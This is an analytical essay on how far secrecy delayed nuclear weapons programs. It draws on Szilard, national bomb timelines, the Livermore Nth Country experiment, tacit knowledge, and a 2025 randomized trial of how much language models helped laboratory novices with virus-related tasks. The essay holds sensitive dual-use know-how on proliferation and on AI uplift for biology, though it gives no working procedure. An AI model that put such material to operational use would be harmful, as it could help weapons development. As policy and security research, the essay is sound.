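In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published Katja Grace's study of Szilard. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusion that his secrecy efforts as a whole, including secrecy about the graphite result, "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation" but may not have made much difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The summary gives no estimate of the delay in months and includes a caution that nobody has independently vetted the conclusions.

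"In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes, as they looked at the time. In 1940 Szilard couldn't know that Germany would give its program little money or fail to find good graphite. A one percent chance of preventing a German atomic bomb easily justified withholding a paper. He could have been right to insist on secrecy even if it caused no actual delay. People who cite the graphite case as a success for secrecy often mean that withholding the paper was a good decision, but say that it delayed the German program.

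### What secrecy costs its keepers

Keeping quiet can alert a rival. Georgii Flerov's letter to Stalin about the missing American papers is the famous example. The American physicist Herbert York thought the lack of any American response to a published Soviet discovery also helped convince the Soviets that the Americans had a large secret project.

It's less clear that the silence changed anything. Ord says the Soviets noticed the missing names in 1940, but Flerov wrote his letter in April 1942. By then Soviet spies had reported on the British and American work, and, according to Carnegie Quarterly, Soviet scientists had learned of American and German research from a 1940 *New York Times* article. Stalin's order came five months after the letter, and Holloway connects the order with the news from Germany. The missing papers may have made the other warnings easier to believe, and for a rival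 with no spies they could have been the main warning.

Secrecy also keeps information from a country's allies and its own scientists. The British made the same mistake about graphite as the Germans and favored heavy water, partly under the influence of French scientists who had escaped to England. Weart thinks the Columbia result could have led them to a different approach, and the Americans did eventually share it with them. American physicists, in turn, spent two years without considering the kind of uranium bomb that would work, until the British explained it. Briggs kept the MAUD report from his own scientists by filing it away, which he couldn't have done if it had appeared in a journal.

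Compartmentalization, the rule that people learn only what they need for their own task, has similar effects inside a project. Wartime Los Alamos gave its staff colored badges that determined what they could know. Oppenheimer softened the rule by holding a weekly colloquium for the white-badged scientific staff, presumably because he thought they worked better when they could talk to each other. When Bernstein arrived at the laboratory as a young physicist in the summer of 1957, nobody would tell him or his office mate anything, even what they were supposed to do, so they worked on a problem of their own. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner applied for patents on ideas about fusion and learned that the ideas were classified, because weapons scientists had already had some of them.

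Compartmentalization doesn't always slow a project down, because a group that doesn't know how others are approaching a problem is free to approach it differently. In 1948 the Soviets set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb. They gave one group what Fuchs had sent about the American design and kept it from the other, which included Andrei Sakharov. The Soviets tested Sakharov's design first, in 1953, and Holloway finds no evidence that intelligence played a role in it.

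These costs don't appear in an estimate of delay bought, which only concerns the rival's date. A government usually cares about its lead, the time between its own success and its rival's, and secrecy changes both dates:

change in lead = delay to the rival − delay to the secret-keeper

If secrecy delays a rival's program by twelve months and delays the program of the country keeping the secrets by four, that country's lead grows by eight months. Quoting twelve months as the benefit overstates it by half.

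## Comparing one program with another

The record of a single program can't show how fast that program would have gone with more information. But several countries have built nuclear weapons, and some knew much more than others when they started. If information determined how fast programs went, the best-informed ones should have taken the least time.

Ord calls the wartime projects something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers tried to build a bomb. Differences in information don't explain the outcome well. Britain was ahead of the United States on theory and had given its project moderate support by 1940, while the Americans left theirs to a badly run committee for half the war. The United States then spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three, and got the bomb. Japan's project grew to about 100 researchers, and the Soviet one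 had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Political commitment is the most obvious difference between the programs, though not the only one. For instance, Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, and both the Soviets and the Japanese were short of uranium.

### Where to start the clock

The first five countries to test nuclear weapons are hard to compare because the starting dates of their programs are much less certain than the test dates, which everybody agrees on. Two standard histories, Margaret Gowing's *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) and John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), give starting dates for Britain and China. For France, the sources point to very different years. Billaud and Journé write in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (2008) that France set up its atomic energy commission in 1945 partly to develop weapons.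 The history website Not Even Past dates the official decision to build a bomb to 1958.

| Country and first test | Early start | Years to test | Late start | Years to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 1945 | August 1939, letter that won Roosevelt's support (Ord) | 5.9 | Mid-1942, major commitment (Ord) | 3 |
| Soviet Union, August 1949 | September 1942, Stalin's directive (Holloway) | 6.9 | August 1945, Stalin's decree (Holloway) | 4 |
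| Britain, October 1952 | 1940, moderate support (Ord) | about 12 | January 1947, ministers decide to build a bomb (Gowing) | 5.7 |
| France, February 1960 | 1945, atomic energy commission founded (Billaud and Journé) | about 14 | 1958, official policy (Not Even Past) | about 2 |
| China, October 1964 | January 1955, Mao's decision (Lewis and Xue) | 9.8 | June 1959, Moscow withdraws promised help (Lewis and Xue) | 5.3 |

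France was the slowest of the five if we count from the early dates, but if we count from the late ones, it was the fastest and Britain was the slowest.

The late French date is misleading because most of the work came before it. The commission's weapons office opened in 1954 with five employees, and soon after 1957 its successor had about 600. Although no government had authorized a bomb before the decision of 1958, the project was already well along by then. The early date is also misleading, because Billaud and Journé themselves say that the military program really started only in the early 1950s.

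The political decision to start a program and the first official interest in one don't mark the same stage of work in every country. If scientists began work before the political decision, counting from that decision makes the program look fast. Counting from the first official interest can include years when the government was still deciding, which makes the program look slow. Starting from a physical event, such as the startup of a reactor that makes plutonium, gives a more consistent comparison, but it leaves out the earlier years, when lack of knowledge probably caused the most delay.

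### What the British already knew

Britain is the best test of how much information can speed up a weapons program, because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed information to the Soviets and later worked for the British program until his arrest in 1950. Britain also had his colleagues, who could explain things in person, and it had no reason to suspect that the information was a trap. Even so, Britain took 5.7 years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test, while the Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's decree.

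The British were slower than the Soviets at both main stages. Gowing dates the startup of the first British plutonium reactor to October 1950, three years and nine months after the decision to build a bomb, and the test came two years later. The Soviets took two years and ten months to get from the decree to a production reactor, and another fourteen months to reach the test.

The British case puts a rough limit on claims about how much publication could have sped up a weapons program. Nobody could have learned more about the bomb's design from journals than the British had learned by helping to make it. That knowledge was not enough to give Britain a bomb in the late 1940s, because the country still had to spend years building reactors and chemical plants.

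But the limit applies to a program with British resources. Britain was short of money and could not use tens of thousands of prisoners as construction workers. The British record does not rule out that a Soviet program with everything the British knew could have finished in less than four years.

The Americans had also kept British scientists away from the plutonium works at Hanford, and in 1946 Congress cut off most of the exchange of atomic information. The British therefore knew most about designing a bomb and least about producing plutonium on a large scale, which was the slow part. A complete account of Hanford might have saved them a good deal of time. The British case is strong evidence that a stolen bomb design can't replace industry, but much weaker evidence about the value of secrets about the industry itself.

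### The second race

The same five countries later built hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful and use an ordinary atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. By then each country had uranium, reactors and a working weapons laboratory. Each mainly lacked an idea, so this comparison should show the effect of information more clearly.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Interval |
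|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 12 August 1953 or 22 November 1955 | 4 years, or 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | 15 May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| China | October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

The Soviet Union has two possible dates for its first hydrogen bomb test because people disagree about what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Nuclear Museum treats the explosion of August 1953, which yielded roughly 400 kilotons of TNT, as the first test of a Soviet thermonuclear device. The physicist Hans Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analyzed its fallout, said it was not a true hydrogen bomb. *Sakharov's turning point*, a 2014 blog post, describes a later explosion as the first Soviet H-bomb test. That bomb was designed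 for three megatons, but the Soviets set it off at half strength. The Soviets were nine months behind the Americans if the 1953 test counts, and three years behind if it doesn't.

The Soviets were even ahead by one measure, dropping a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft. The American device of 1952 was too bulky for an aircraft to carry, whereas the Soviets dropped their 1955 bomb from one. Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, points out that the Americans did not do the same until May 1956, six months after the Soviets. Goncharov, who worked at the Soviet weapons laboratory, concludes that the Soviet Union had caught up by 1955 despite starting four years after the United States. This measure favors the Soviets more than any other available, but the dates he uses are correct.

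### Did the fallout give it away?

The Soviets had a spy in the American program until 1946, so the obvious explanation for their speed is that Fuchs gave them the hydrogen bomb too. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that he can't have done. They obtained a secret history that Bethe had written in 1952 and interviewed him about it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Fuchs knew the American plans of 1946. By the end of 1950, Bethe wrote, every important point of those plans had turned out to be wrong.
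2. The Americans reached the design that worked in 1951 through what Bethe called "a series of accidents". It would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets had arrived at the same design by themselves.
3. The first American test, in November 1952, spread debris around the world, and a competent scientist could have worked out the essential idea from it.
4. The Soviets tested a bomb of this kind three years later. Bethe agreed that this was about how long they would have needed to study the debris and build one.

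Hirsch and Mathews admit that they don't know whether the Soviets used the debris. Their best evidence that anyone could have used it comes from Bethe, who told them that British scientists had said in 1960 that they got the idea from fallout the Americans had shared with them from the 1955 Soviet test.

The British tested a hydrogen bomb in May 1957, just under eighteen months after the Soviet test of November 1955. Those dates don't support Bethe's view that the British had needed about three years to build theirs, which would make the Soviet interval look normal. If it takes about eighteen months to build the bomb after learning the idea, the Soviets would have learned it in the spring of 1954, during the second series of American hydrogen bomb tests and long after the first American test.

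A top-secret Soviet document covers exactly those months. In *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) reported that the Soviet Union had made its first comprehensive study of fallout between March and June 1954. Their only sample from the 1952 test, collected in March 1953, had about a hundredth of the radioactivity they needed for a thorough analysis. For the 1954 tests, they flew aircraft over China as well as the Soviet Union and got better samples. They concluded that the American bombs resembled the Soviet bomb of August 1953, which Bethe did not count as a true hydrogen bomb.

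That report says the Americans had built much the same thing as the Soviets, so Kurchatov's group can't have found the new idea in the debris. This is a serious problem for the fallout theory, especially since the report was secret and not part of any dispute over credit. It doesn't quite rule the theory out. A smaller sample could have shown what type of bomb it was, and another laboratory might have seen more in the evidence than Kurchatov's group did.

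Others have disputed the theory on different grounds. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991) disputes the claim that the debris would have led a competent scientist to the idea. In the same year, a Russian physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews to provoke the country's weapons designers into replying. The designers first rejected Western accounts of their bomb's origin in a 1993 lecture, which *Soviet scientists speak out* describes. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) then replied to the translated article in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, after some restrictions had lapsed. They had the usual reason to deny copying, but Kurchatov's report supports them on this point.

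The weakest part of the argument may be its first step. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Fuchs sent the Soviets another report in the spring of 1948 that contained the idea that later made the American bomb work. Goncharov traces the idea to a patent application that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann filed in May 1946. So the Soviets seem to have had a version of the idea seven years before they tested a bomb based on it, and the Americans had it for almost five years before they recognized its use.

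The 1948 report did speed up the Soviet program, but indirectly. Soviet leaders took such detailed information as proof that the Americans were hard at work, so they set up a second group alongside the existing one, led by Igor Tamm and including Sakharov. Within a few months Sakharov had invented the design that the Soviets tested in 1953. Beria had the 1948 intelligence shown to Tamm only in the spring of 1950. A search for stolen ideas in Sakharov's original design would therefore probably find nothing, even though the group was set up because of a stolen report.

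### The French hint

France took the longest of the five and then succeeded eleven months after a tip from Britain. The tip looks decisive from the dates alone, and Billaud and Journé describe what happened in enough detail to check whether it was. Pierre Billaud ran the French weapons design center at Limeil, near Paris, until 1966 and was responsible for one of the two devices that France tested in 1968.

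- April 1967: Michel Carayol, who worked at Limeil, writes a short note that contains the essential idea. Almost nobody takes it up.
- 4 and 5 September 1967: at a meeting of the scientists involved, the head of research schedules three tests for the summer of 1968, two of a rival design and one of Carayol's.
- 19 September 1967: the French military attaché in London delivers a message from Sir William Cook, who had directed British work on the hydrogen bomb. It convinces the few people who hear it that Carayol is right.
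- 21 September 1967: the managers redirect the tests to Carayol's design.
- 24 August 1968: the first device works. A second works two weeks later.

The French already had the idea when Cook told them. Billaud says that without Carayol's note they would have struggled to understand the message and might have suspected a trick. Two weeks earlier, they had also decided to test Carayol's design. He thinks preliminary calculations would soon have shown that the rival design was inefficient, and that Cook therefore saved them "one or two months".

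Billaud took part in the program and has a reputation to protect, and a bigger role for Cook would mean a smaller one for French scientists. In a note to the article, he recalls an earlier dispute over the subject with a journalist who came to him in 1996, convinced that the story must involve a mole and suitcases full of banknotes. Billaud told him that the British had made the first approach, but the magazine still ran the piece under a headline about how France had stolen the secret. But Billaud also admits that he did not react well when he first saw Carayol's design, which someone protecting his own standing would not invent.

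That admission makes his estimate less secure. The leading people at Limeil had left the idea alone for five months, and without Cook they might have kept giving it too little attention. Billaud also thinks they would have tested a small version before a full-sized one. The Pacific tests that he and Journé mention all took place between May and October. If the small version had been tested late in the 1968 season, the full-sized test might have had to wait until the next year, so a few weeks' delay in the laboratory could have postponed it by most of a year. If both versions had been ready in time, the laboratory delay could have had no effect on the date of the full-sized test.

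Other causes explain much more of the eight and a half years. The Defense Ministry refused to pay for research on hydrogen bombs, because it wanted ordinary atomic warheads for aircraft, missiles and submarines and worried about the cost of even those. In July 1962, when someone suggested to President de Gaulle that 1970 was a long way off for a hydrogen bomb, he agreed but said that such things take time. Then he realized that China might get there first. In January 1966 he demanded a test by "1968 at the latest", and the French met his deadline with four months to spare.

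France took two years and seven months to get from that demand to the test. China, which according to Billaud and Journé had worked hard on a hydrogen bomb from the beginning, took two years and eight months after its first atomic test. The two intervals are similar partly by chance, since the Chinese had begun thinking about the problem before 1964 and the French before 1966. But France's long interval looks much less mysterious if we exclude the years when nobody in power wanted the bomb.

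Priority also caused problems. Billaud lost his post in March 1966 because he wouldn't promise quick results, and his successor knew little nuclear physics. Billaud describes the next eighteen months as harassment that destroyed trust between colleagues and left people unwilling to argue at meetings. Calmer pressure might have worked sooner.

A shortage of enriched uranium may also explain the French delay. China's first atomic bomb used enriched uranium, so the Chinese had a supply from 1964. France began with plutonium, and its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte did not produce weapons-grade uranium until 1967. If the French needed that uranium for a hydrogen bomb, they could not have acted on a tip in 1964 or 1965 until the plant produced it. Billaud and Journé don't mention a shortage, but they say that the designers planned a large atomic warhead around enriched uranium after 1963. This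 suggests that the designers expected to have some, but doesn't show when they got it. There is much better evidence that the delay was due to low priority.

Debris from other countries' tests may also explain part of the pattern. The Americans gave fallout samples to the British but none to the French, who collected their own on the ground and learned little from them. Billaud regretted that France had not done more to analyze other countries' tests. This would explain why Britain was quick and France was slow, but not why China was quickest of all, which Bethe called a puzzle he had no solution to. With only four countries following the first, several explanations fit about equally well, so the comparison can at most weaken those that require France and China to have been similar.

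### Counting the programs that never finished

All five of these countries succeeded. Others gave up, had their programs stopped by war or foreign pressure, or took decades. Leaving them out makes building a bomb look easier and faster than it is, but programs that never finished are hard to include because they have no completion time to average.

Survival analysis deals with programs that ended before they succeeded. Medical researchers developed it for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and who are known only to have lived at least that long. Researchers comparing weapons programs can likewise count each program for as long as it ran and drop it from the count afterwards, without guessing when it would have succeeded.

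Take six invented programs. Three get a bomb, after four, six and eight years. Two give up, after five and seven years, and one is still running after ten. The average for the successful ones is six years. To use all six, an analyst looks at each year in which a program succeeds and asks what share of those still running got that far:

| Year | Still running | Succeed | Estimated share still without a bomb |
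|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

The share falls below half only in year eight, so the typical time is eight years, not six. The method assumes that abandoned programs would otherwise have done about as well as the rest. This is doubtful for nuclear weapons, since governments are more likely to abandon a program that is going badly. In that case, even eight years is too short.

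To study causes, researchers model the hazard, which is the chance that a program succeeds in a given year if it hasn't already. A common form is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where h₀(t) is the hazard in year t for a program without outside help, x is 1 if the program has help and 0 if it doesn't, and e^β is the number by which help multiplies the hazard. Further terms can stand for wealth, industry, enemies and so on.

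Turning a published hazard ratio into an estimate of delay requires knowing how fast the program would have gone without help. Suppose help doubles the hazard, meaning the chance of success each year, and that the hazard is the same every year. A weak program with a 5 percent chance each year would take twenty years on average without help and ten with it. A strong program with a 25 percent chance would take four years without help and two with it. The same doubling therefore saves the weak program ten years but the strong program only two.

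### What the studies of proliferation found

In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that had started dedicated weapons programs before 1970. All seven had succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that had started since then, only three had a bomb by the time he wrote, and those three had taken about seventeen years on average. The second average leaves out the programs that had not succeeded, so the real slowdown is larger.

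Physics and engineering that had been secret in 1945 were much easier to find by the 1970s and 1980s, yet programs took longer. This counts against the idea that information set the pace. In his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists work well when their rulers leave them alone, and that many of the later programs belonged to governments that meddled, demanded quick results and rewarded loyalty. His case studies include Iraq's failure and China's success. Billaud's account of 1966 fits the argument fairly well, but the French still got their bomb on time.

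The later programs also belonged mostly to poorer countries with less industry, and they faced export controls, which the main supplier countries tightened from the mid-1970s. Comparing programs from before and after 1970 can't separate these causes.

Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), a statistical study of countries in the second half of the twentieth century, examines help rather than obstacles. It finds that countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire weapons. Kroenig defines sensitive assistance as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help with building a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

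That definition groups documents with materials and whole factories, so the result doesn't show how much the documents alone helped. Suppliers also choose their clients, and they may prefer governments that are determined and close to success. Such governments would probably have done better than average without help, but a simple comparison attributes the difference to the supplier. Cook, for example, gave his tip to a country that had a strong laboratory, an order from its president and, although he didn't know it, the answer. A table of assisted and unassisted programs would count France as a success for assistance, although according to Billaud the tip saved a month or two. The comparison can also understate the effect of help, because a program that is doing well may not ask for it. Libya bought centrifuge equipment and a weapon design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network,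 and still gave up in 2003 without a bomb.

Export controls, unlike assistance, are meant to slow a program down. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), Lisa Langdon Koch argues that they matter even when they don't stop a determined government, because they delay its program and frustrate the people running it. R. Scott Kemp disagrees about centrifuges, the technology that worries governments most. Centrifuges enrich uranium in small plants that are hard to detect, and in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) Kemp argues that many countries could build simple ones without imports that suppliers could refuse to sell.

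The early history supports Kemp. Ord, drawing on Kemp's work, recounts that the American, British and Soviet programs all tried centrifuges during the war and abandoned them. Small teams later made them work with relatively minor changes that relied on existing engineering. The resulting centrifuges were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and kept adjusting it, and no foreign government was withholding the solution from them.

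Koch and Kemp could both be right. A government that tries to buy its centrifuges can lose years when suppliers refuse, while one that trains its own engineers loses little time. The effect of controls would then depend on which route governments choose, and the controls partly influence that choice. An average over all programs would hide the difference between the two routes.

There are also few cases to compare. Only ten countries are known or generally believed to have built nuclear weapons, and a common rule of thumb is that a hazard model needs about ten successes for every cause it includes. By that rule, there is only enough evidence to study one cause. Researchers count each country in each year as a separate observation, which gives them thousands of observations but still only ten successes.

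The biggest obstacle to estimating how long secrecy delayed weapons programs is that no program has ever run without it. The United States stopped publishing before any country had a bomb, and every government since then has kept its weapons work secret. Export controls have varied over time, so the studies can compare programs that got extra help with programs that didn't. This comparison gives some evidence of how much leaks shortened the delay, but the studies have no example of full publication from which to estimate how much delay secrecy caused.

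Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the inner workings of a few biological weapons programs. The Soviet program lasted longer than the American one and employed far more people, but in her account it got less out of its time and staff. She attributes much of the difference to organization. American scientists could work together and move between research and production, while the Soviets hid their program behind civilian institutes and kept its parts separate, which made it hard to pass on hands-on skill. Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had similar troubles on a smaller scale. If she is right, much of the delay in covert programs comes from their own secrecy, and an estimator who compares them with an open program will wrongly attribute some of that delay to information that other countries withheld.

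## Testing what information is worth by experiment

Comparisons between countries can mislead because suppliers choose whom to help. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding who receives the information.

The fairest way to decide who gets a set of documents is by chance. If researchers flip a coin for each of 200 people, the flips will divide talent and motivation about evenly between the two groups, along with qualities that nobody thought to measure. If one group then does better, either the documents helped or that group was stronger by chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a difference. Researchers can't assign whole countries this way, so they have to work with small groups of people who do part of the job.

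### Three physicists at Livermore

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without using secret information. France had become the fourth nuclear power, and officials wondered how hard it would be for a fifth or "Nth" country to build a bomb. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design one using only unclassified technology, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

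David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just received their doctorates, began work in the spring of 1964. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the laboratory expected them to need a year. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, Pipkorn left in 1966, and Dobson and Selden finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work. They could use the laboratory's computers and read anything in the open literature. The committee that supervised them communicated with them only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions could not reveal secrets.

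The laboratory judged the design credible. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as the Hiroshima explosion. *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memo from Fulton to colleagues, reported that three young physicists working part-time had produced a workable design.

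The physicists produced only a design on paper, so the experiment didn't test plutonium production, the part of the project that took the Soviets longest. A member of the laboratory's staff estimated that the plutonium plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people, and called this the weapon's major expense.

The experiment also had no comparison group. Livermore didn't give a second team the classified reports and time them, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what the secrets were worth. It does suggest a rough upper limit on the time they could save. A team that stole a complete design and needed no time to understand it would have saved the three years that Dobson and his colleagues spent. A team that had to check the design first, as Khariton's did, would have saved less. And if the country was still building its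 reactor, some or all of the time saved on design would have been spent waiting for the reactor.

A government in a hurry could probably have finished in less than three years. The physicists chose the harder of the two kinds of bomb partly because they found it more interesting, and two critics at the laboratory said a real government might care more about quick results. A government could also have assigned more people. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and they listed possible leaks of secret information they had come across there.

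The upper limit applies only to the 1960s. Dobson and his colleagues knew that a bomb could work and could read twenty years of published research on explosives and reactors. Kurchatov had neither advantage in 1943, so the same secrets were probably worth more to him.

Researchers can now repeat this kind of experiment cheaply by using AI agents instead of physicists. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test in which agents try to reconstruct specialized biology software from limited public information. The institute, a British government body, wants to know whether withholding part of a tool actually keeps it from anyone. An experimenter can run many attempts and vary how much each agent gets to read, which Livermore could not do with three people.

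### Skill that documents do not carry

In his briefings on the experiment, Frank recalled a common postwar belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He said most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for skill that people have but documents do not convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* adds that some of it perhaps can't be put into words.

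MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. In an article for *The Independent*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

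If they are right, some of the delay attributed to secrecy has another cause. A rival without experienced people will be slow even if it can read everything, because reading doesn't provide that experience. The time it spends gaining experience should be counted in all three histories, with or without secrecy or spies, so it cancels out when an estimator subtracts one date from another.

The Livermore experiment is an obvious objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis, because the three physicists designed a weapon without anyone teaching them how. A defender of the thesis can reply that the physicists never had to make anything and might have run into trouble as soon as they tried. That is a good reply about manufacturing but a weaker one about design, which the thesis also covers.

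Another objection is that Britain was slow even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with a partial list of what a country needs for a bomb besides the will to build one, including bomb material, processing plants, money and institutions that can run a large construction project. A shortage of any of these, such as Britain's lack of reactors, could hide or eliminate the effect of tacit knowledge on when a country gets the bomb.

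People can also acquire tacit knowledge by practicing. Soviet metallurgists learned to work plutonium within months of getting some, without an American to show them how. This suggests treating the acquisition of tacit knowledge as one more task in the project, with a duration that depends on how many failures the program can tolerate. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly counts the loss of such skills as only one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

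### A trial with 153 novices

Biologists disagree about tacit knowledge too, and in biology researchers have been able to run a randomized trial. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now outperform experts on many written tests of biology, and some people worry that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much such help raises a person's chance of completing a task. If the main obstacle is skill that text can't convey, the uplift in a laboratory should be small.

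Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory, four hours a day, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

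The participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled steps in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the tasks could not be combined into a usable procedure. Participants were told what each task had to achieve but not how to do it. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them, a precaution similar to Livermore's rule about writing.

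The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

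In the detailed results, the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the early ones. If a few more people in one group get started, that group can stay ahead through all the later steps.

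After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to combine the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the AI might have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. Choosing an analysis after seeing results usually calls for some caution, but other versions of the model gave similar answers.

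### How many people a trial needs

Nine people completed the core tasks. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, so the order of the two groups means almost nothing. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group shows how far the trial was from being able to detect a modest effect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with help. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (its power). For a rise from 6 to 12 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.162 / 0.0036, or about 350 people per group. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

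| Completion without help | Completion with help | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8% | about 2,550 |
| 6% | 12% | about 350 |
| 6% | 21% | about 80 |

(The formula is an approximation, and with so few successes an exact test needs somewhat more people.)

Hong and colleagues planned their study around pilot work suggesting that 19 percent of participants would finish without AI and 40 percent with it, a difference that 75 people per group would be enough to detect. Fewer people finished in the actual study. At that lower completion rate, they calculate that they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would mean a rise from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

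The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find, and the last row of the table shows that a trial of about the same size could detect it. The 2025 result makes it unlikely that those models helped novices that much, but such a trial could easily miss the effect of a program that saves one rival in twenty from failure.

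Researchers can learn more from a trial by recruiting more people or by measuring a step that more of them complete. Most participants could grow cells, so a smaller trial can detect a difference at that step. But someone estimating the delay needs to know about the finished product, and a group that gets further before failing may not produce anything sooner.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The result seemed to support the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. In the AI group, 56 participants appeared to have chosen the right pieces of DNA for the assembly task, a step they could do entirely on a computer. Only 12 of them finished the task, and the other 44 seemed to have failed at the lab work.

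Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records. Many of the 56 participants had ordered the right pieces along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be 12 out of 29 (41 percent) instead of 12 out of 56 (21 percent). The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

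If all 60 people who ordered materials had used the right ones and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who sort out the DNA correctly may also be better in the laboratory. But it seems clear that part of the missing uplift was due to a lack of information, which a better model could supply.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn against relying on laboratory inexperience for security. They base their argument on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. Hong and colleagues' data give them some support. More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, a skill that biologists usually learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video can apparently teach some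 skills that are hard to write down.

Machines may also do some of the laboratory work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a Chinese laboratory where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. Its users need less skill, but people built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and repaired breakdowns. Nobody has shown that a novice could use it to do anything dangerous.

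### Trials before and since

Other experiments have mostly been smaller or done on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. With groups that small, only a very large effect would be detectable.

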